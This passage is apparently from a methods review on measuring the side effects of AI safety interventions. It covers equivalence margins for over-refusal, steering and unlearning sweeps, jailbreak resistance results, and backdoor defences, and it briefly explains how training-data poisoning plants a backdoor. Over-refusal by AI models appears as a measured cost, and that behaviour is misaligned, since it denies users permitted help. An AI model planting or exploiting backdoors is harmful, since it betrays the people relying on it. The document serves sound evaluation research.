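The one-sided figures are correct for a non-inferiority test, but Singh presents them as the requirement for an equivalence test with an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero. An equivalence test has to rule out differences beyond the margin in both directions, and with these numbers of questions it would do so only about 60% of the time. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 restores the 80% chance and gives the figures in the last column, which are 39% higher. Fewer than ten evaluations may therefore have been large enough.

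GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many questions, because compression changed fewer of the model's answers on it. The margin matters even more, since reducing it from 2 points to 1 quadruples the number of questions needed, to 8,656 for the one-sided test on MMLU. If the model is actually slightly worse, the test needs even more questions.

A test is still needed when two models have identical scores. In 145 of the published comparisons, the two models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, on an MMLU subject with 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. The measured change is zero, but the 90% interval is about ±6.9 points.

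Most comparisons were inconclusive, showing neither equivalence nor a significant difference. Among newer models from one vendor, 78% of comparisons were inconclusive and 17% met the 2-point margin for equivalence. Among older models that volunteers had compressed, 69% were inconclusive and 5% met the margin.

Singh recommends that developers state a margin, run the paired test, report how many answers changed, compare the number of questions with the number required, and release the individual answers. A safety paper could do the same for over-refusal with little extra work, because its authors already have the answers.

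### Equivalence across training runs

To show that a training method has small side effects, the team again needs several training runs, and each run counts as one observation.

Suppose five runs of a method change over-refusal by +0.4, +1.6, +1.0, +0.2 and +1.8 points. The mean is +1.0 and the 90% interval runs from +0.3 to +1.7, so the method passes if the allowed increase is 2 points. If the team had stopped after the first two runs, the mean would have been the same, but the interval would have run from −2.8 to +4.8. It would have been wider partly because the multiplier for the standard error is 6.31 with two runs, compared with 2.13 with five.

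Knopov and Shvai examined an earlier experiment that compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs of each. The average scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale where 1 is perfect, yet the equivalence test failed with a margin of 0.01. In simulations based on the variation between those runs, a test with two runs per method passed only about 3% of the time. Even if the two methods were equally good, an 80% chance of passing would require 12 runs of each. A failed equivalence test with two or three runs is therefore very little evidence about the method.

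### Who should set the margin

No statistical formula can determine how much extra over-refusal is acceptable. One way to judge a margin is to calculate how many extra refusals it would allow. If 1% of a service's ten million daily requests resemble the test prompts, an increase of 2 percentage points means 2,000 extra refusals a day.

The importance of an increase also depends on the starting rate. A 2-point increase raises over-refusal by a quarter if it starts at 8% but triples it if it starts at 1%. Gringras acknowledges that a fixed margin has this problem and also reports results for margins of 1, 3 and 5 points.

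The margin should also be proportionate to the benefit. For drug trials, FDA caps the margin at the established drug's whole known effect, so that a new drug can't pass after losing all of that benefit, and it usually expects a smaller margin. Similarly, a margin of 2 points may be acceptable for method A, which prevents 14 harmful answers per hundred harmful requests, but is harder to defend for method B, which prevents 1.6. The rates of unnecessary refusals and prevented harmful answers are not directly comparable, because a harmful answer may do far more damage than an unnecessary refusal, and because services receive many more harmless requests than harmful ones.

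A developer has an incentive to choose a wide margin, since it makes the test easier to pass. The people who will run or use the system have to deal with the extra refusals, so they should help choose it. Where that isn't possible, the paper can report the interval and the number of changed verdicts so that readers can apply their own margin. Method B, for example, would pass with a margin of 1.5 points but fail with a margin of 1.

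### Margins chosen after seeing the data

A team that chooses the margin after seeing the interval can make any method pass. Method A fails with a margin of 2 points, but it would pass if the team then raised the margin to 3.

A near miss can tempt researchers to widen the margin after seeing the result. *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (2026) reports one interval from −0.3006 to +0.0506, which extends past a margin of 0.3 by 0.0006. The result would have passed with a margin of 0.4, but the paper does not claim equivalence.

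Even a margin set in advance can leave room for interpretation. Singh registered a margin of 2 points for the audit and added that a claim's own margin would also apply if it stated one. No source stated one, but Singh at first treated the largest difference each source reported as its margin. This raised the number of evaluations that seemed too small from one to five. Singh later withdrew that reading because a measured result is not a standard, and the final count was one.

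Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that margins are rarely easy to justify. They propose giving up fixed margins and reporting the smallest margin that the data support. That margin is about 2.7 points for method A's effect on over-refusal and about 1.2 points for method B's.

Earlier critics objected that a method always passes a margin calculated from its own results, and that an identical repeat of the experiment would pass that margin only about half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that such a margin is still a valid upper bound on the effect, and more useful for making decisions than a pass or a fail. The team can legitimately say of method A, "We are 95% confident that over-refusal changed by less than 2.7 points", but "A passed an equivalence test with a margin of 2.7 points" would mislead readers. The team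 also has to fix the confidence level in advance, because choosing it after seeing the results would invalidate the bound.

Zhang and Yang make this distinction in their study of AI judges. They use the term "exclusion bounds" for the margins they calculated from their data, and they do not claim equivalence. When one of these bounds was as wide as 0.43 standard deviations, they treated the result as inconclusive.

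Zhang and Yang also caution that effects below such a bound can accumulate when a process repeats. The same can happen with successive versions of a model. Five updates that each add 1.5 points of over-refusal could all pass a test against the previous version with a 2-point margin, but together they would add 7.5 points. Medical researchers call this biocreep. To catch it, the evaluator should also compare every new version with the same early one.

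### Benchmarks that cannot show damage

A narrow interval does not help if the benchmark cannot detect the damage. In drug trials, the ability to detect a real difference is called assay sensitivity. The EMA notes that a trial without it makes two treatments look more alike than they are, so a badly designed trial is more likely to find equivalence. Poor design does not create false successes in this way when a trial aims to show a difference.

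Prompts that are too easy can hide a rise in over-refusal. Suppose only 50 of 500 harmless prompts look harmful enough that a model might refuse them, and an intervention makes the model refuse five more of those 50. Over-refusal on these difficult prompts has risen by 10 percentage points, with an interval from 3 to 17. Because the 450 easy prompts dilute the increase, over-refusal on all 500 has risen by only 1.0 point, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.7, and the intervention passes a test that allows a rise of up to 2 points.

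An evaluator can check for this with a positive control, an intervention that should fail. In the invented example, method C raised over-refusal from 8% to 30%, so those prompts can detect at least severe damage. For utility, the evaluator could add a little random noise to the weights and see whether the benchmark score falls. A control that causes damage only slightly above the margin is the most informative, because even a poor benchmark may detect a badly broken model.

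Sometimes a comparison within the study serves the same purpose. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests whether cheaper models can match GPT-5.2 at turning written rules into workflows. On the same 635 rules, one model was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within a margin of 5 points, while another would have needed a margin of 12, so the test could distinguish a good substitute from a poor one.

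The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. Singh found that changing only the rule for extracting final answers from the same written answers raised one model's score on school mathematics from 23.2% to 56.6%. An intervention that changes only how a model presents its answers could therefore look like a large loss of ability, and changing the rule between the tests before and after an intervention could hide a real loss.

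Benchmarks may also differ too much from real use. Gringras gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The safety score for sycophancy rose from 33.7% on multiple-choice questions to 53.3% on open-ended ones, while the MMLU score fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. Part of each gap may come from the scoring, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge marked the others. But both gaps are several times larger than a 2-point margin, so equivalence on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence of equivalence in conversation.

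Knopov and Shvai explain that adding prompts from the same benchmark or doing more training runs reduces uncertainty about the result on that benchmark, but not about whether the benchmark represents the intended use. For over-refusal, the best addition is a sample of harmless requests from the service where the model will run, including borderline ones that a cautious model might refuse.

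## Comparing methods at the same strength

An equivalence test compares one method with the original model. Papers also compare methods with each other, often running each at its default strength. But developers choose these defaults themselves, and side effects usually grow with strength. The method with the more cautious default therefore tends to show fewer side effects, even if it would cause more than the other method for the same safety benefit.

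In the invented example, the model refused 8.2% of harmless prompts under method B and 30.0% under method C. Suppose the team now tries B at higher strengths and C at lower ones, where 1 is the default strength.

| Strength | B: harmful prompts carried out | B: harmless prompts refused | C: harmful prompts carried out | C: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | | | 14.0% | 8.6% |
| ½ | | | 6.0% | 11.0% |
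| 1 | 18.4% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 14.0% | 10.4% | | |
| 4 | 6.0% | 19.0% | | |

When both methods bring harmful compliance down to 6%, B refuses 19.0% of harmless prompts and C refuses 11.0%. C looked worse than B because C's default setting was much stronger.

### Matching the benefit or the cost

The team can also reverse that comparison by fixing the side effects and comparing the target effects. If it accepts over-refusal of up to 10%, linear interpolation between the measured points gives harmful compliance of about 9% for C and 15% for B. The real curves may bend, so the team should run both methods at the estimated strengths to check these figures.

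In either design, the team should choose the level in advance and tune the strengths on separate prompts. If a method can't reach the level at any strength, the paper should report that rather than compare the method at an easier level.

The measure used for matching also has to change with strength. Once harmful compliance has reached zero, a stronger setting can't lower it but can still raise over-refusal, so a wide range of strengths would count as matched. The team should then match on over-refusal instead, or find harder harmful prompts.

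### Strength sweeps and flat curves

In a strength sweep, the evaluator runs a method at many strengths and plots harmful compliance against over-refusal, joining the points in order of strength, starting from the unmodified model. If one method's curve shows less over-refusal at every level of harmful compliance, that method is better on these two measures. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much harmful compliance the developer needs to remove. The evaluator needs to plot utility separately.

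Methods should be tested over a wide range of strengths. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested most of their adjustable steering methods at 14 strengths, with the largest typically 25 times the smallest. Some weak interventions slightly improved scores on unrelated tests. Reversing the steering direction removed or reversed the gains on MMLU, so those gains did not come from just any small disturbance.

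If harmful compliance and over-refusal both stay flat across the sweep, the method may be inert or the range may have been too low. One can find out by raising the strength until something changes. If harmful compliance starts to fall, the earlier range was too low. If utility collapses while the model still carries out harmful requests, the method disturbs the model without affecting the target. If nothing changes even at a hundred times the default, the intervention is probably not reaching the model. When the strength is set by the learning rate, the curve may stay flat for several settings and then move suddenly, because rounding can erase small weight updates.

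### Eleven refusal directions on Gemma

A sweep can also start too high. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, built 11 steering vectors from different kinds of requests a model should decline. Some requests were dangerous, some asked for unqualified professional advice, some were incomplete, and some treated the model as a person. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6.

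They then steered Gemma-2-9B along each vector and tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

| Source of the vector | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 97 |
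| General harmful requests | 95 / 25 | 97 / 59 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| Unqualified advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

The same coefficient pushes the model harder along some directions than along others. At a coefficient of 30, the advice vector looks far less precise than the incomplete-requests vector, with over-refusal of 82% against 38%. At 10, however, the advice vector's over-refusal is only 29%, and it refuses slightly more harmful prompts than the incomplete-requests vector does at 30. Joad and colleagues conclude that all 11 vectors work like one knob that raises refusal of harmful and harmless prompts together. The choice of vector mainly affects how the model refuses, for example by citing the law or by explaining that it has no body.

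The curves are better evidence that the vectors turn a shared knob than that they have identical trade-offs. Even at the lowest strength, the model refused 89% to 97% of harmful prompts, so refusal had little room to rise across nearly the whole sweep. With 100 prompts, differences of a few percentage points could be chance. Testing strengths between 0 and 10 would better show whether some vectors are more selective.

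The starting point is also uncertain. The researchers included 50 of the harmless prompts, half the set, because the unsteered model had refused them. At strength 10, over-refusal is only 20% to 29%, but that drop should not be credited to steering, because some of the original refusals may not happen again on a second run. In the table for Llama, the unsteered model refuses 26% of harmless prompts, not 50%. Running unsteered Gemma again and scoring it the same way would give the proper baseline.

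### Calibrating unlearning by mixing weights

Unlearning methods are hard to sweep because each new setting requires another training run. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, found a cheaper way to adjust the strength afterwards, by averaging the weights from before and after unlearning:

θ = (1 − α)θ_original + αθ_unlearned.

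With α = 0 this is the original model, with α = 1 the fully unlearned one, and with α = 0.5 every weight lies halfway between the two. The evaluator tests several values and keeps the largest α at which

R(θ) > τ × R(θ_original),

where R is the score on material that the model should keep, and τ is a share close to 1. After this calibration, all methods should have about the same retained performance, so the evaluator can rank them by how much they forgot.

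Wang and colleagues measured both retention and forgetting with a score called extraction strength. They give the model a question and the beginning of the correct answer, and find the shortest beginning from which it completes the rest word for word. If it needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. They chose this score from five candidates because its ranking of models changed least under jailbreaks, fine-tuning on the forgotten material and other attacks.

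Plain gradient ascent and NPO were hard to compare before calibration because gradient ascent removed nearly everything, including what the model should have kept, while NPO kept more but forgot too little. The table shows the calibrated results for Llama-2-7B after it unlearned 10% of a set of facts about invented authors.

| | Extraction strength, retained facts | Extraction strength, facts to forget |
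|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.828 | 0.831 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 0.777 | 0.098 |
| Gradient ascent with the prediction penalty | 0.777 | 0.279 |
| NPO | 0.777 | 0.370 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.702 | 0.492 |
| PO | 0.754 | 0.740 |
| RMU | 0.787 | 0.753 |

Researchers had often treated gradient ascent and its variants as ineffective. In this comparison, the two variants that also protect the retain set removed more of the facts to forget than NPO did at the same retained score. Plain gradient ascent, which had seemed the most thorough method, removed less than NPO and also preserved less of the retained performance. RMU would have ranked first on retained score alone, but both it and PO lowered the score on the facts to forget by only about a tenth.

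The new ranking did not hold in every test. When Llama had to forget only 1% of the facts, plain gradient ascent beat NPO, scoring 0.133 against 0.254 on the facts to forget, where lower is better. It also kept slightly more of what the model was supposed to retain. Wang and colleagues suggest that such wins may come from excessive unlearning that doesn't carry over to reworded questions. That explanation fits some of their results on a smaller model, Phi-1.5, but not this Llama result, because gradient ascent also did better on the reworded questions. On Phi-1.5, NPO did about as well as the two protected variants, or better. The researchers had also tuned every method carefully, so part of the variants' success comes from better settings.

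Mixing can weaken a method that went too far, but it can't strengthen one that did too little, because α stops at 1. A low rank may therefore mean that the method is poor or that its developer stopped training too early. To find out which, the evaluator has to train the weak method again at a higher strength and calibrate the result. Matching is also only approximate, since the retained scores in the table range from 0.702 to 0.787.

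Wang and colleagues considered tuning each method's training settings instead. They found the models so sensitive to those settings that even intensive tuning often failed to restore retained performance, whereas mixing changed the scores smoothly.

Later work has added checks that this 2024 procedure lacks, such as the minimum amount of forgetting set by Gulati and Wunder's 2026 test. Research on quantization also gives a reason to test the mixed model at 4 bits, because mixing shrinks weight changes that may already be too small to survive rounding. Feng and colleagues showed in 2025 that recovery tests can teach a model the answers, so a score's stability under renewed fine-tuning is weaker evidence that the score measures remaining knowledge.

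### Prompting against activation steering

In an October 2026 study, Yang and colleagues used trade-off curves to compare 23 steering methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two sizes of Gemma-2. Each method had to make the model bring a given concept into its answers, and an AI judge scored the concept's presence from 0 to 2. They tested nearly all the methods on 500 concepts.

They also measured 11 side effects, including changes in fluency, relevance to the request, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, jailbreak success and refusal of harmless requests. They divided each change by the full range of its scale and averaged the 11 results into a composite score, so a score of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points.

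The prompting baseline added a short instruction before the user's request, which another model had written for each concept. On both models, no activation steering method had a larger target effect than prompting without also having a larger composite side effect. A-PSR, for example, raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. A-PSR had beaten prompting on an older combined score that counts only the concept, relevance and fluency, but this advantage disappeared when the comparison included more side effects.

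Prompting isn't necessarily the best choice at every strength. The prompting baseline is a single point because a prompt has no adjustable strength, and A-PSR reached larger target effects than the prompt did. A developer who needs that much effect may have to accept the extra damage. Steering methods that trained their intervention generally had better curves than those that computed a direction directly from activations.

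An average of 11 measures could also depend on the weight given to each. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights. In 99.8% of them on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger, no alternative had both a larger target effect and smaller side effects than prompting. When they drew weights concentrated on a few measures, the figures fell to 88.6% and 92.1%.

That last result matters for safety teams, who may care about one side effect far more than the rest. A 22-point rise in over-refusal, as with method C, raises the composite by only 0.02 if nothing else changes. The ranking of methods by over-refusal also agreed poorly with most of the other rankings. A team worried about over-refusal should therefore look at the over-refusal curve by itself.

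The task also differs from most safety work because the prompts and training examples asked for the concept even where it didn't fit, so a successful method makes the output somewhat less relevant. The single-layer methods all acted at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model but 48% of the way through the larger. Some of them might have done better at another layer.

### What "equal strength" means for sparse autoencoder codes

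A team that matches strength still has to choose what to measure. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this choice can change the result. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes a model's activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. The code lists the amount of each feature. Different ways of computing the code give different amounts for the same activation, so an intervention on the same features can be stronger with one code than with another.

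The researchers used pairs of sentences that call for different next words, such as "is" and "are". They took the difference between the two sentences' activations, kept the part that a fixed group of features describes, and added it to one sentence's activations. If the model then gave the other sentence's word a higher probability than the original word, they counted it as a transfer. They tested the autoencoder's usual code and an alternative, which they rescaled in several ways to match the usual code's strength.

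Whether the two codes look interchangeable depends partly on how their strength is matched. On 304 new inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, the usual code produced 175 transfers. When the researchers matched the total length of the added vectors, the alternative lost 11 of these transfers and gained one elsewhere, and the codes' effects on the gap between the words' raw scores differed by 0.181 on average. When they instead matched the KL divergence of the model's next-word predictions, both codes led to the same decision on every input, and the average difference was 0.021.

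KL matching has an advantage in this test because the predictions it matches include the two words that define the outcome. It also sets a separate strength for each input, using the model's answer to that input. The KL-matched random controls for steering vectors avoid this by using unrelated prompts. When Zhang and colleagues left the two answer words out of the KL calculation, the average difference rose slightly to 0.029, and the alternative lost two transfers it had kept before.

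KL was not always the closest match either. On 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself", the average difference was 0.085 with total length matched, 0.047 with KL matched, and 0.012 with length matched separately at each word position. With one set of specially constructed codes, the search found a matching strength for only 16 of 40 inputs, and the inputs without a match may be the ones on which the codes differ most. A comparison should therefore name the matched quantity and the prompts used for matching, and include the inputs that failed to match.

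### AlphaSteer

Some methods try to avoid the trade-off by changing their strength from prompt to prompt. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed steering vector with one computed from the model's own activation h:

h′ = h + λΔh.

Here λ is the strength and Δ is a matrix chosen so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to an ordinary refusal vector r for harmful ones.

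They first use the activations from many harmless prompts to find the null space, the directions in which those activations stay close to zero. A projection matrix P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in those directions. They then set Δ = MP and fit M by regression so that MPh is as close as possible to r for harmful prompts. In practice, they treat the smallest variations as zero, so the steering on harmless prompts is small but not exactly zero.

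Suppose activations have two dimensions, with harmless ones like (3, 0) and harmful ones like (2, 1). P deletes the first number, and M multiplies r by the second. The harmless prompt then gets no steering, and the harmful one gets all of r. But a new kind of harmless prompt at (2, 0.5) gets half of r, because the method protects only the directions found in its harmless examples.

Sheng and colleagues tested seven kinds of jailbreak built from 100 harmful questions. For comparison, they also applied r to every prompt.

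| | Jailbreaks resisted: original | Fixed vector | AlphaSteer | Harmless questions answered: original | Fixed vector | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 100.0% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 4.0% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 100.0% | 97.3% | 97.2% | 71.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 82.0% | 6.0% | 79.2% |

This is better evidence of precision than most papers offer. The target effect is large on all three models, so the method is not inert. The fixed vector serves as a positive control, because its heavy over-refusal shows that the harmless questions can reveal damage. In a strength sweep, utility stayed nearly flat as λ increased, which is evidence of precision because resistance to jailbreaks rose over the same range. Sheng and colleagues also measured the steering vectors and found them much shorter on harmless prompts than on harmful ones,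 as intended.

The side effects may still not be negligible. The harmless questions are the 250 in XSTest, so AlphaSteer added 3 refusals on Llama, 4 on Qwen and 7 on Gemma. Refusals rose on all three models, and Gemma's increase of 2.8 points is larger than the 2-point margin in the earlier examples. The two mathematics tests probably had 100 questions each, since every score is a whole percentage. If 10% of the answers changed between right and wrong, the 90% interval for the change in accuracy would extend about 5 points either way.

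The most useful further control would be to put harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates. Jailbreaks often use role-play, ciphers or strings of odd text, which make the model's activations unusual whatever the request. If AlphaSteer also refuses a request in cipher for a cake recipe, it is reacting partly to the template. CAST, one of the paper's baselines, steers only when a prompt resembles harmful ones. It scored zero on both mathematics tests on all three models, apparently because it mistook the problems for harmful requests.

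The developer could also test this with a sham version that keeps the same null space and r but has M fit on unusual harmless prompts instead of harmful ones. If the sham version resisted jailbreaks about as well, the original would be detecting unfamiliar prompts in general rather than harm. The harmless test prompts should also come from sources unlike those used to compute the null space.

### Steering that looks specific until the prompts change

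A steering method built to protect known cases may not protect new ones. One method that Goyal and Daumé tested removes any part of the over-refusal direction that lies along the direction for genuine refusals. They also built versions of the other methods that accounted for harmful requests. Steering largely preserved refusal of plainly harmful requests, but the weakness to jailbreaks remained despite these precautions.

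They found the same pattern with a different target. They steered models to follow a supplied text when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The steered models did so more often and still answered well when there was no text, but they also became more likely to follow irrelevant or misleading texts. A test without such texts would have made the steering look specific.

Changing the language alone can expose side effects. Yang and colleagues set each method's strength using English requests, then tested it at that strength in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows some of their results for the smaller Gemma. Each figure is the change from the unsteered model's score in the same language, with scores on scales from 0 to 2.

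| | Gain in concept score, English | Gain, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

DiffMean, which adds the difference between two average activations, had the same target effect in the other languages but reduced relevance more than twice as much. Its loss of fluency also rose, from 0.26 to 0.58. An evaluator who checked only the target effect would have missed both increases. A strength that is acceptable on the original prompts may be too high on others, so evaluators need to measure the trade-off curve again on prompts from each setting where the model will run.

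In the full comparison, 11 of the 13 methods reduced relevance more in other languages than in English. The two exceptions, FLAS and a single-layer version of A-PSR, also lost some of their target effect, and FLAS lost more than half. Their side effects were probably smaller because the steering had become weaker.

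## How papers have reported weak methods as clean ones

Researchers have rechecked several published methods with controls the original papers lacked. Some methods did less than reported, and some side effects had looked small only because of how a benchmark measured them.

### Backdoor defences and the never-poisoned twin

An attacker usually plants a backdoor, or hidden behaviour, by poisoning the model's training data. With an image classifier, the attacker might add a small pattern to some of the training pictures and label them all "aeroplane". The trained model then classifies ordinary pictures correctly but outputs "aeroplane" whenever the pattern appears.

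A backdoor defence tries to remove this behaviour from the finished model, for example by fine-tuning it on clean pictures or deleting some of its neurons. The benchmark BackdoorBench reports how often the attack still works afterwards and how much accuracy the model lost on ordinary pictures. Fine-tuning and deleting neurons can change a model's accuracy even if it never had a backdoor, but papers usually attribute the lost accuracy to removing the backdoor.

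Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, measured that general effect. For each poisoned model they trained a twin with the same recipe and random seed but without the poison, and ran the identical defence on both. If Q is accuracy on ordinary pictures, the twin's loss is

tare = Q(twin) − Q(defended twin).

The name comes from the weight of an empty container, which a scale subtracts. BackdoorBench's software does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most twins had ten poisoned pictures in their training data. The researchers used a twin only if the attack worked on it less than 5% of the time.

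The table shows the percentage points of accuracy lost with four of the eight defences tested against BadNets, a standard attack. The figures are averages over 11 training runs.

| Defence | Reported cost, on the poisoned model | Cost to the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

Fine-tuning barely lowers the unpoisoned twin's performance, so most of its reported performance loss depends on the model having been poisoned. SAU and I-BAU lower the twin's performance more than the poisoned model's, so we can learn little from their reported losses about how much removing the poison hurts performance. An eighth method, ABL, severely degraded most of its twins, which lost 33 points on average.

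Subtracting the tare (the accuracy a clean twin loses under the same defence) does not isolate the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor, because the poisoned models started 2.06 points below their twins. Suppose a defence brings every model to 92% accuracy. A twin that starts at 94% loses 2 points and a poisoned model that starts at 92% loses none, so the subtraction gives −2 even if removing the backdoor had no effect on accuracy. Comparing the two models after the defence instead would include any lasting damage from the poison. Averaged over seven defences, the subtraction gives a loss of 0.36 points and the comparison after the defence gives 2.42. Xu and colleagues therefore print both figures beside the reported loss and do not correct it.

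### The scheduler setting that left models undertrained

On three of BackdoorBench's sixteen attacks, fine-tuning seemed to improve accuracy. Xu and colleagues traced this to the scheduler, which lowers the learning rate during training. The rate starts high so the model learns quickly, and ends low so it can settle.

BackdoorBench trains its models for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and for most attacks it lowers the learning rate gradually. For WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware, the configuration schedules the first drop at epoch 100, when training is already over. BackdoorBench kept the schedule that the attacks' original developers had used for runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs, so these models trained at the starting rate throughout and ended up undertrained.

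A defence that fine-tunes such a model also finishes its training. The researchers swapped only the schedules of WaNet and BadNets to confirm that the scheduler was responsible. The last column averages results for three defences (fine-tuning, NAD and fine-pruning, which deletes neurons and then retrains). A negative accuracy loss is a gain.

| Attack recipe | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before the defence | Cost to the twin, in points |
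|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, as supplied | Never falls | 91.50% | −1.84 |
| WaNet, corrected | Falls gradually | 94.18% | +0.78 |
| BadNets, as supplied | Falls gradually | 93.71% | +0.50 |
| BadNets, with WaNet's schedule | Never falls | 91.09% | −2.08 |

Correcting the schedule turned an apparent gain of 1.84 points into a loss of 0.78, and giving BadNets the faulty schedule turned a loss into an apparent gain. The faulty schedule produced gains and the correct one produced losses in 131 of 132 combinations of defence and training run. These twins had no working backdoor, so backdoor removal can't explain the gains. On the poisoned WaNet models, whose results a leaderboard would show, the correction shrank the apparent gain from 3.07 points to 0.25, with an interval that includes zero.

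The fault is easy to reproduce in a second toolkit, BackdoorBox, which trains its WaNet model for 200 epochs and lowers the learning rate properly. When the researchers cut training to 100 epochs but left the learning-rate drops scheduled at the same epochs, the resulting model started 8.61 points lower, and fine-tuning then "improved" it by 6.10 points.

The same three defences also removed the BadNets backdoor more often with the gradual schedule, in all 33 cases compared with 15 of 33 without it. A benchmark that uses undertrained models can therefore make a defence look both less effective and less damaging to the model than it would be on properly trained ones.

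### A rating that counts gains as zero

An accuracy gain from a backdoor defence ought to make a reader suspicious, but BackdoorBench's rating removes the warning sign. The defence effectiveness rating is

DER = ½ [max(0, ΔA) − max(0, ΔQ) + 1],

where ΔA is the fall in attack success and ΔQ the fall in accuracy. Suppose attack success falls from 95% to 5%. If accuracy stays the same, the rating is ½ (0.90 − 0 + 1), or 0.95. If accuracy rises by 3 points, ΔQ is negative, the formula replaces it with zero, and the rating is again 0.95. Using the accuracies on the public leaderboard, Xu and colleagues found that this happened in 13 of 15 results for the undertrained models and in none of 25 for a comparison group of properly trained ones.

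They then looked for papers that had relied on the affected results. Of 252 papers that cite BackdoorBench, they read the 48 that propose a defence against backdoors already in a model. Two of these used results from the undertrained models to claim that their defence does not reduce accuracy. One introduced TSBD and reported that its average accuracy was "higher than the original No Defense models", at 91.70% compared with 91.34%. The other introduced CGD and reported a 3.4% improvement on WaNet.

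The researchers repeated the WaNet experiment with each method's released code. TSBD raised the twin's accuracy by 1.11 points under the faulty schedule and lowered it by 2.59 under the corrected one. CGD raised it by 2.43 points under the faulty schedule and lowered it by 0.41 under the corrected one. The twins' gains were 38% and 66% as large as the poisoned models' gains, so the schedule accounts for much of the apparent improvement under the original settings, but perhaps not all of it.

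The problem appears in only two of the 48 papers, and in each it affects only a sentence or so about accuracy. One person classified the papers, and no second reader checked the results. In fairness to BackdoorBench, its 2022 paper disclosed the schedule for WaNet and Input-Aware, and a user who receives an undertrained model does gain accuracy by fine-tuning it. The rankings also barely changed, because all defences against one attack start from the same model. After the correction, 3 of 28 pairs of defences swapped order on WaNet, and none of these pairs had differed reliably before. The experiments covered small image classifiers, so the effect sizes may not carry over to language models.

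### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to find what to change in a model. Developers had taken high scores on standard tests as evidence that an autoencoder's features, the directions it learns, correspond to concepts the model uses. But they had not run the same tests on a control autoencoder that could not have learned those concepts.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built three such controls. An autoencoder has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. One control froze the decoder at its random starting values, and another froze the encoder at its own. The third, called "soft-frozen", let the decoder's directions move but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

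The paper's main claim is that these partly random versions match fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. In the interpretability test, one language model describes a feature based on the texts that activate it most. Another model then uses the description to predict which of 100 passages activate the feature, so guessing would score about 0.5. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same.

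The table gives results for one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs. Probing tests whether a single feature can identify a topic or sentiment. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| Version | Share of variation reproduced | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
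| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single control matches the trained version on every measure. The editing score of 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen version, which is only a partial control because each feature could still move a long way towards a real one. Each feature's direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, but this still allows a cosine of √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, with a direction perpendicular to the starting one, and random directions are nearly perpendicular to almost any concept. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required cosine to 0.95, the score fell to 0.681, and with the decoder fully frozen it was 0.554.

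The editing score should also be compared with a baseline of 0.5, which is about what an edit that does nothing should score. The score averages how often the chosen fact changes, which should be about 0 for such an edit, and how often the other facts stay the same, which should be about 1. Against that baseline, the frozen decoder is much closer to an edit that does nothing than to the trained autoencoder. At a later layer of the same model, even the fully trained autoencoder scored only 0.512, so there was almost no effect to compare.

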